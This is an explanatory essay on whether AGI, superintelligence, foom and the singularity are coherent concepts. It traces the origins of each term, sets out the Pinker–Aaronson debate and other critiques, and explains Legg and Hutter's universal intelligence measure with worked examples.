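# Whether AGI, superintelligence and the singularity are coherent ideas

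## What AGI, superintelligence, foom and the singularity are said to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the technological singularity are things that some researchers expect computers to become or bring about. An AGI would be a machine that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, usually at about the level of a person. A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI, and each improvement would speed up the next. "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion within one system. "Singularity" is the loosest term and means a point at which technological change becomes drastic.

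The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that any of these words names something that could exist. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange of essays with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), he predicted "just better and better gadgets" and no "omnipotent superintelligence or wonder algorithm", adding in brackets "or singularity or AGI or existential threat or foom".

If Pinker is right, a laboratory that sets out to build AGI has no describable goal, and a forecaster who gives a date for it is not predicting any definite event. The dangers of AI would then be the dangers of particular products. Pinker lists software that puts people out of work, sorts them unfairly or fools them, and he would address each problem with its own remedy, as societies do with falls, fires and drownings. If he is wrong, that approach could miss a danger that comes from one machine being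 good at most things at once. The answer also matters to lawmakers. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that nobody could write a regulation to fit every definition of AGI now in use.

Pinker's sentence runs together several ideas that came from different people, decades apart, and that claim very different amounts.

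### Where the words come from

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of these ideas. I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would do it better than any engineer, and the machines it designed would be even better designers. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth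 century, but it was not.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959 but had not yet named it. Good's 1965 paper added a fairly modest definition, which compares a machine with people activity by activity. The definition contains no unit of intelligence and does not require the machine to be able to do everything.

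The present meaning of "the singularity" comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge argued that minds greater than human ones would speed up progress so much that people's ways of predicting the future would fail. He described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He gave four possible routes to it: AI, large computer networks that might "wake up", people so closely coupled to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

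The word was already in use in the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. So by 1993 "singularity" could already mean accelerating change, runaway intelligence, or the loss of foresight that either might cause, and readers have to work out which one a writer intends.

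Vinge also distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are like human minds but run much faster, from strongly superhuman ones, which would differ in kind. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years might never arrive at one human insight. Aaronson's main example of a superintelligence in his exchange with Pinker, an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster, is weakly superhuman.

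The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" appears to be in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. He wrote it to warn that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the military balance between states. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can stand in for a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. They need not copy the brain or be conscious. His main criterion was whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He thought a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. He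 also thought it realistic that AI would develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence altogether.

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term, did not know of this paper when he began using it. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought this too edgy, because the specialised programs of the day were real AI as well. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel also explains why the editors rejected "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's preferred phrase. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess program as strong as IBM's Deep Blue, and philosophers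 already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He liked "AGI" partly because it echoed the g factor, a statistical factor that summarises why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The book came out in November 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

The word "general" in AGI marked a contrast with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that the vast bulk of the field worked on narrow AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise told Scientific American that after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, some researchers felt their colleagues had lost sight of the field's first aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers "AGI" as a pejorative that separated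 researchers who did meaningful work from everybody else.

Early definitions of AGI differed. Pennachin and Goertzel's, which the policy researcher Helen Toner quotes in a 2026 essay, describes a program that solves a variety of problems in a variety of domains, controls itself, and has, among other things, "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Gubrud had explicitly left out consciousness. A later introduction by Wang and Goertzel doesn't mention worries or feelings, and describes intelligence as a general-purpose capability that can extend to fundamentally new areas. They added that finding the precise definition was part of the field's work.

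"Foom" became known through a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The word imitates the sound of something going up in flames. Yudkowsky held that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected progress to spread across many systems and their makers. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, begins with Good's older definition, from 1965. Foom adds to Good's idea the claims that the improvement is sudden and happens in one place. Good's argument doesn't depend on either claim and would still work if the improvement took a century and involved a thousand laboratories.

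The usual definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, though Vinge had used the word before him, in 1993. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) quotes Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine but looser, because "virtually all" allows exceptions and "of interest" leaves someone to choose the domains.

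### From "general" to "unlimited"

The table lists four claims about what a machine could do, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it says of a machine | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| General, as opposed to narrow | It handles many kinds of problem, some of them new to it | Proof that every kind of task needs a machine of its own |
| Human level | It does most intellectual work at least as well as a person | Proof that machines cannot reproduce some large part of human thought |
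| Superintelligent | It far outdoes every person in virtually every field | Proof that people are already near the ceiling in many fields |
| Unlimited | It can solve any problem whatever | A single problem that no machine can solve |

Each claim implies those above it. A machine that outdoes everybody in virtually every field is at least as good as a person, and a machine as good as a person at most intellectual work is not narrow. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, note that AI could go from less capable than people to more capable without having a person's particular mix of strengths and weaknesses, so superintelligence does not require a humanlike stage.

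A proof that no machine can solve every problem would rule out the unlimited machine, but it would not refute the other three claims, just as the limit set by the speed of light does not rule out fast cars.

The point applies to Pinker, who complains that when people describe AGI without going in a circle, they describe "a kind of omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant power to solve any problem". He objects that no physical system can foresee the workings of the world in every detail. That is true, but it counts only against the last row of the table. Goertzel had already conceded that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", though he wrote that some systems can be more general than others. Good's machine also has limits, since by his own argument it could design a better one.

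The strong version that Pinker describes has precedents. Gubrud reported the singularity as an acceleration of progress to an "essentially infinite" pace, and Vinge imagined a universe of "benevolent gods", but neither man put these flourishes into a definition. Pinker also argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. If this second argument succeeds, it counts against claims much further up the table. A difficulty is that the weakest claim may already be true. Toner thinks that the first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a sense that earlier systems were not.

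The singularity and foom have no row of their own because they concern the speed and manner of change. Someone could expect superintelligence to arrive after decades of ordinary engineering and still think foom is a fantasy. "Existential threat", the remaining item in Pinker's list, is a possible consequence, and whether it depends on any of the four claims is a separate question.

### Four senses of "coherent"

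People mean different things when they call these ideas incoherent. An idea is *recognisable* if we could tell whether something fits its description. A square circle is not recognisable, because nothing anyone could draw would count as one.

An idea is *realisable* if physics and computation allow the thing it describes to exist. A perpetual motion machine is not realisable, because thermodynamics forbids it, even though anyone would recognise one after watching it drive a mill for a century without fuel.

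An idea is *unified* if the word for it refers to one real property rather than an arbitrary mixture of several. A decathlete's score is a mixture. Officials use a table to convert ten performances into points, and a different table would sometimes produce a different winner. The score is real and anyone can check it, but it doesn't measure any single property of the athlete's body.

Lastly, an idea is *fixed* if its criterion stays the same as machines improve. "A fast computer" is not fixed, because the same computer that counted as fast in 1990 counts as slow now.

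An idea can fail in one of these ways and pass in the others, so proving one fault does not prove the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep their complaints separate. They say that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting standard, so it isn't fixed, and that it is vague, so borderline cases are hard to recognise. They also doubt that general intelligence is one robust phenomenon, which is a doubt about unity, and they consider this the deeper difficulty. They do not conclude from any of this that a machine could not have broad abilities.

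Aaronson's sped-up Einstein, by contrast, is meant to show that superintelligence is coherent in the first two senses. Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence or of superintelligence. He claims that nearly everyone would call such a machine superintelligent, and that it is possible in principle if the mind is a kind of computation. Neither claim depends on whether intelligence is one property or many, so Pinker could be right that intelligence is not unified even if Aaronson is right that a superintelligence is recognisable and realisable. They do disagree about whether the fast Einstein would deserve to be called superintelligent.

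There are three main positions in the dispute. Pinker holds that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms serving particular goals, and that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept. Aaronson and others hold that the ideas can be made definite enough to reason about, and that the remaining work is engineering. Other writers take a position in between and find "AGI" only vague. Toner, for example, thinks the word was useful while the technology was far off. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose more specific goals.

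## The case that there is no general intelligence to build

Pinker accepts that machines can think, but he objects to the word "general". He holds the computational theory of mind, according to which thinking is information processing and could happen in silicon as well as in neurons. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he treats existing AI as proof that knowledge, reasoning and purpose need no soul and no special powers of brain tissue.

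### Pinker's argument in steps

The fullest version is in his June 2022 exchange with Aaronson, and with one addition from his earlier writing it runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. A goal is neither intelligent nor stupid in itself, so someone or something (an engineer, or natural selection) has to build it into the system from outside.
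3. No physical system knows every law of its world, down to the last flap of a butterfly's wing. It has to learn about the world one domain at a time.
4. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
5. So nobody will build a general intelligence or a superintelligence, only better devices for particular purposes.

Pinker uses "using information" to mean computing in ways that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. "Attaining a goal" includes balancing conflicting goals. In his basketball example, a tactic that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to throw the game, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules.

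The remark about learning one domain at a time goes back to Steven Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract adapted for Popular Science, he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue a goal in a particular domain. People have modules for finding food, charming mates and bringing up children. Computers may be programmed to solve some human problems, such as recognising faces, but not others, and to take on problems that people can't solve, such as simulating the climate. He contrasts this with what he calls the elixir view, the assumption that intelligence is a single substance that can solve any problem if there is enough of it. He thinks anyone who drops that view will see that it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed "human-level intelligence".

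Pinker also told Aaronson that most definitions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained. In the mystical ones, AGI can solve any problem. He added that Alan Turing avoided the question of definition by asking whether a machine could fool an observer, and that observers are easy to fool.

This is a fair criticism of much of what people say about AI. In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Nobody has a unit in which one mind could be a thousand times smarter than another. But Good's and Gubrud's definitions are neither circular nor mystical, because an observer could check whether a machine meets them without first defining "smarter".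 Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis also contains a formal measure, which Pinker overlooks when he says that no logician has ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence.

### The sped-up Einstein

Aaronson has no definition, so he gives an example. Suppose a computer simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original ran, starting with the physics Einstein knew in 1904. A year of thought would take just under nine hours, so the simulation would reach special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. After one year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking as Einstein at his peak. Aaronson puts the simulated Einstein in a comfortable simulated study, where he can talk to human physicists and propose experiments, though the wait for results would feel very long to him.

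Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks this group would soon be the leading intellectual force on earth, leaving people little to do except understand its ideas and carry them out.

Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He chose the example to avoid assuming anything that might turn out to be impossible. Einstein's brain existed, and if thinking is computation, a computer could in principle do what that brain did, and do it faster. Since Pinker accepts that thinking is computation, he can't easily dismiss the example. Aaronson concludes that whether people can achieve superintelligence is an engineering question, and allows that the answer may be "not for millennia".

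Pinker replied that a fast Einstein might not deserve the name. "In many areas Einstein was no Einstein", he wrote. Einstein did poorly on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell, also a genius, proposed that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to such a government. Greater speed would not have changed this advice. Pinker takes this as a sign that brilliance is a collection of particular abilities rather than a general power. He added that current AI doesn't think as Einstein did, and that raw speed is little help in searching for theories or waiting for experiments. Aaronson answered the point about theories by saying that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts, in addition to the speed.

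The jibe about world government works against anyone who supposes that a superintelligence must be wise about everything, but it is a weaker objection to Aaronson. A physicist who did a century of Einstein's work every five weeks would change the world whatever he thought about foreign policy. Pinker does have a point under Bostrom's definition, which requires outdoing people in virtually every field, because a lone Einstein would outdo them only in physics. Aaronson's larger group comes closer to meeting that definition, but as a team.

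### From recognisable to realisable

A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson (2022) relayed a question from the blogger Sarah Constantin about how Pinker could defend the g factor in people but reject general intelligence in machines. Pinker answered that g measures differences among people and has no bearing on AI. He also explained what he meant by "incoherent" by comparing "superintelligence" with "superpower".

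Pinker thinks the idea of "superintelligence" is as useless for understanding AI as the idea of "superpower" would be for designing machines. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, superhuman strength, X-ray vision and so on, and would recognise Superman on meeting him, but it doesn't follow that refugees from Krypton have an advanced physiology called "superpower". Nor does it follow that athletes would become Superman if they took enough anabolic steroids, though steroids do make people faster and stronger. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see through flesh, but each uses its own technology, and the idea of "superpower" wouldn't have helped anyone design them.

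In making the comparison, Pinker conceded that people could define superintelligence and could even recognise it if they saw it. He denied only that it was coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson replied that by "coherent" he meant roughly "we could recognize it if we saw it". By that test a miracle and a perpetual motion machine are coherent, though presumably impossible, while a square circle is not coherent. Pinker had listed all three as things people could define and recognise, which was a slip in the case of the square circle. Aaronson saw Pinker's concession as a big departure, because he had understood him to be denying that anyone could recognise a superintelligence. The concession is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about circular definitions, since nobody can use a circular definition to recognise anything.

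After that concession, the dispute is about what physics allows. Pinker names no law that rules out superintelligence the way thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. He doubts we will meet Superman because people imagined him without understanding how things work. But people also imagined flying machines long before they understood flight. Aaronson remarks that someone from a few centuries ago would think we already had superpowers, because we can summon any of several billion people onto a screen in our hands.

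Aaronson also gives a positive reason to think that superintelligence is possible. He asks about a mind that would exceed von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded the average person. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy budget all limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never tuned it for algebraic number theory. It would be an odd coincidence if a brain shaped by these constraints had reached the limit of what physics allows. This is a plausibility argument, and it leaves open how far above von Neumann the limit lies and how long anyone would take to get there. Aaronson asked Pinker whether he was predicting that machines able to do everything important better than people were thousands of years away. That position would be consistent, but it is a forecast, and anyone who holds it accepts that the idea of superintelligence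 makes sense.

Pinker came closer to conceding the possibility in a later conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Deutsch argued that because computers are universal, some program must exist that would count as an AGI. Pinker agreed that in theory a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, could converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. But he objected that this gives engineers no idea how to build such a system.

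The superpower comparison is stronger as an argument that intelligence is not a single thing. The abilities people would like to have need not share one mechanism, and progress on one may not help with the others. But the comparison exaggerates how hard it is to combine them. A single computer can hold a translator and a chess program, whereas no one knows how to fit flight and heat vision into a single body.

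### One machine for every job

Pinker doubts that anyone would want a general machine even if it were possible. He asked Aaronson why engineers shouldn't just build the best possible self-driving car, language translator, dishwasher-emptier or babysitter, and who would care whether the car was good with children. In his conversation with Deutsch, he gave the example of a machine that could both fly people across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery. He said that specialisation is more efficient and is found everywhere in the human body and in technology.

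Deutsch answered with the example of his washing machine. Fifty years ago, a washing machine's electronics were a custom circuit that could do nothing else. Manufacturers now use a general-purpose chip because programming a cheap universal computer costs less than designing a circuit from scratch. Pinker pointed out that nobody would choose that chip to play video games, which need a powerful graphics processor. Deutsch accepted that some hardware will always be specialised, above all the parts that handle input and output, but said it may still be convenient to make the underlying computation general.

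They are both right, but about different costs. A machine that flies and performs brain surgery would have to carry the equipment for both jobs everywhere. Software is more like the chip, because a company pays to develop it once and can then sell copies for many purposes. A program that does a hundred jobs tolerably well may therefore be a better business than a hundred separate programs.

Deutsch's second reason for wanting generality concerns research, where nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, nobody looking for ways to generate more electricity would have thought the properties of the uranium atom relevant, so a machine limited to subjects that seemed relevant would never have invented nuclear power. In Walker's transcript, Pinker replies that he can see why such a machine would need no constraints on its knowledge, but asks why it should need none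 on its goals. Whether a machine with unlimited curiosity must also choose its own aims is a good question, but a system with fixed aims and no limits on what it can learn is already very different from a gadget.

### Kelly's objections and LeCun's specialised human

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) attributes five assumptions to people who expect a takeover by superhuman AI, and answers each with a "heresy".

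| Assumption | Kelly's objection | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | "Smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions | Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in one line |
| Engineers will make AI general, like the human mind | Human minds are not general, and AI will not be either | Evolution shaped human thought for survival on this planet, and every design trades one strength for another |
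| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit the copying | All computers are equivalent only if time and memory are infinite |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Each dimension of it is finite | Science knows of no physical dimension that is infinite |
| Exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Experiments take calendar time |

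Some of these objections don't count against the more modest versions of the idea. Kelly worries that humanlike thought at full speed may need something like living brain tissue, in which case it would be cheaper to have a baby. That would make Aaronson's simulated Einstein expensive, but the objection doesn't apply to an AI that works in some other way, and Kelly himself expects AI to think in ways that are alien to us. His point about infinity doesn't rule out a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which only has to be far better than people. Kelly does ask why people couldn't already be at the maximum, and Aaronson's remarks about the birth canal are a reasonable answer.

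Kelly's best evidence is the history of machinery. After two hundred years of industry, various machines can outrun people, outlift them and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of AI, where many systems will exceed people in many dimensions but none will exceed them in all. Whether the pattern will carry over depends on whether mental abilities are as hard to combine as physical ones, and the washing-machine chip suggests that they are easier to combine.

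In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. People are good at handling the physical world and one another, but bad at chess compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that a brain can learn an enormous range of things given enough time, memory and data. He noted that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary.

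He was probably right about that. Both men accept that people can learn a great deal, but not everything. If the human mind counts as specialised, a machine could be specialised too and still match a person at most intellectual work. LeCun himself expects machines to reach that level eventually, though not through today's language models.

### From many intelligences to no general one

The weakest step in Pinker's argument is from "there are many intelligences" to "nobody will build a general one". The world has thousands of languages, and nobody speaks them all, but some people speak ten. The number of languages doesn't determine how many one person can learn. Similarly, Pinker's premise about the limits of knowledge rules out only a machine without limits, and leaves open whether one system could have most kinds of intelligence.

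There may not be a separate intelligence for each goal. A basketball player who wants to lose on purpose draws on the same knowledge of the game as one who wants to win. A coach who moves from college to professional basketball has to learn some new rules but can use the same mind. Changing the goal changes which action is intelligent, but it may barely change the mechanism that selects the action.

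Human beings are also a difficult case for Pinker. The gadgets he lists all belong to a single creature that finds food, makes friends, raises children and sometimes does physics. If natural selection could fit so many gadgets into one brain, engineers might fit as many into a computer. The result could count as AGI, because most people's definition doesn't require one algorithm to do everything.

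Pinker's conclusion also depends on the premise that a system which gains one ability must lose too much of another. Kelly supplies that premise when he says that designers "cannot optimize every dimension", and that a Swiss-army knife does many things but none of them very well. This may well be true of minds, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, not every specialised machine. A general AI could lose to a chess program and still beat every grandmaster. It could also run the chess program itself, much as people use calculators. Trade-offs would rule out superintelligence only if they held a general system down to human level, and neither Pinker nor Kelly gives any evidence that they would.

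Comparing minds doesn't require a single scale either. One mind is better than another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some, whatever units we use to measure each task. Mathematicians call this a partial order. It doesn't rank the squirrel and the gorilla, because each is better than the other at something, but it does rank some other pairs.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks words like "big" and "smart" are ambiguous in close cases but usable in extreme ones. He illustrates this with a 2017 joke paper, Garfinkel and colleagues' *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human being because size has many dimensions. A snake may be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface and almost nothing in it, but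 a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

He also responds to the point that today's AI is uneven, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. If the systems keep improving, he says, even their weakest abilities will eventually pass the human level. But abilities that depend on hands, or on long experience of a particular workplace, may improve slowly or stop improving. The cruise ship shows that one thing can exceed another in every dimension, but it isn't evidence that AI will. Pinker's scepticism is still useful here, because success at one group of tasks doesn't guarantee success at the rest. Anyone who forecasts a general machine needs evidence that the abilities improve together.

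### The predictions that failed

Pinker made several factual claims alongside his argument, and some of them have proved wrong. In the 2018 extract in Popular Science, he wrote that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an AGI. That was wrong at the time. Goertzel and Pennachin had published a book about such projects in 2006, and DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, was openly working towards general intelligence. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* notes that many technology firms now want to build AGI.

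The argument can survive this mistake, because people do sometimes pursue incoherent goals, as alchemists did for centuries with the philosopher's stone. But Pinker said there were no AGI projects both because the concept was barely coherent and because an AGI would be "commercially dubious". Investors have since put enormous sums into companies that say they are building one. They may lose their money, but their investment shows that at least some people want an AGI.

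His claim about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is more damaging. In June 2022 he told Aaronson that no one was using it to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could spoof one. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. New Humanist now cites chatbots that churn out emails as an example of how limited AI still is. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a large and growing share of computer programmers no longer write programs and instead supervise AI agents that do.

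This failed claim matters because Pinker derived it from his theory. He said that GPT-3's built-in goal was to extrapolate text, whereas people use language to express and perceive intentions. The program had no means of representing an intention, he argued, and "that's why" nobody used it for real work. His argument assumed that a mechanism built for one goal will be of little use for another. ChatGPT was more than GPT-3, since OpenAI had trained it further on people's judgements of its answers, and a defender could fairly say that engineers had thereby built in a new goal, just as Pinker says they must. But ChatGPT had learned most of what it knew by predicting text, a narrow-sounding goal that taught it a great many skills.

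Pinker also doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before, though he allowed that it might. Alexander recalls that the psychologist Gary Marcus had found GPT-3 unable to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker pointed to models that couldn't tell that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Alexander concludes that we should assume by default that each generation will be better than the last, and that there is no good reason to place the ceiling just below human level.

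Strictly speaking, Pinker's argument doesn't depend on the models' blunders. He said in 2022 that even if new models avoided them all, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI, "whatever that is". The models' successes therefore don't refute his argument, but it is also hard to know what a machine would have to do to count against it.

Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable large language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item that relays a report in The Decoder. But Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, repeated that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous and turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate. In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of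 the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity.

The core argument has become milder too. In the passage from the open letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He no longer claims that there is a separate intelligence for every goal and environment. The new version is much easier to defend, but it is also true of every human being. It would even be true of a machine that far outdid people in virtually every field but still had to run experiments, and such a machine would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

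## The case that general intelligence can be defined

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already published a normative model of general intelligence in 2000 when Pinker told Aaronson that no logician had ever outlined one. Such a model describes how an ideal all-purpose reasoner would act. Hutter called his ideal agent AIXI, and he and Shane Legg later turned the theory behind it into a way of scoring any agent's intelligence. Other researchers have since proposed rival definitions, and while all of them have faults, none is circular.

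### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Pinker also defines intelligence by goals and environments, but he concludes that there must be many intelligences because goals and environments vary. Legg and Hutter instead add up an agent's results across all environments.

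In their set-up, each time an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. The environment determines what earns a reward, so each environment comes with its own goal. Almost any game, puzzle or job can fit this form.

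The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long string of random digits has high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out.
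- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Second, Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Someone who shares that doubt can accept the rewards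 in Legg and Hutter's formula but still dispute the total, because it depends on the weights.

The formula gives sensible results for simple cases. IBM's Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has produced and usually repeats the best one. AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

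AIXI still has to learn from experience and can make fatal mistakes, so it is not the omniscient power that Pinker finds in descriptions of AGI. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because they judge an agent by what it could reasonably expect.

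Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure you had found the shortest program, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some of them run forever and no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable" and look for ways to approximate it. One method is to generate environments at random and test the agent in each.

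Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check completely either. If mathematicians had defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good theoretical defence, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular company has built an AGI.

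### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching reference machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Even a one-bit change halves or doubles a weight.

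Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9. On one reference machine the maze has complexity 1 and the card game has complexity 3, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine the complexities are swapped.

| | Maze simpler (weights 1/2 and 1/8) | Card game simpler (weights 1/8 and 1/2) |
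|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.45 + 0.0125 = 0.4625 | 0.1125 + 0.05 = 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.25 + 0.1125 = 0.3625 | 0.0625 + 0.45 = 0.5125 |

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B on one reference machine and less intelligent on the other, although neither agent has changed and each complexity has changed by only two bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine could change agents' relative intelligence, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple.

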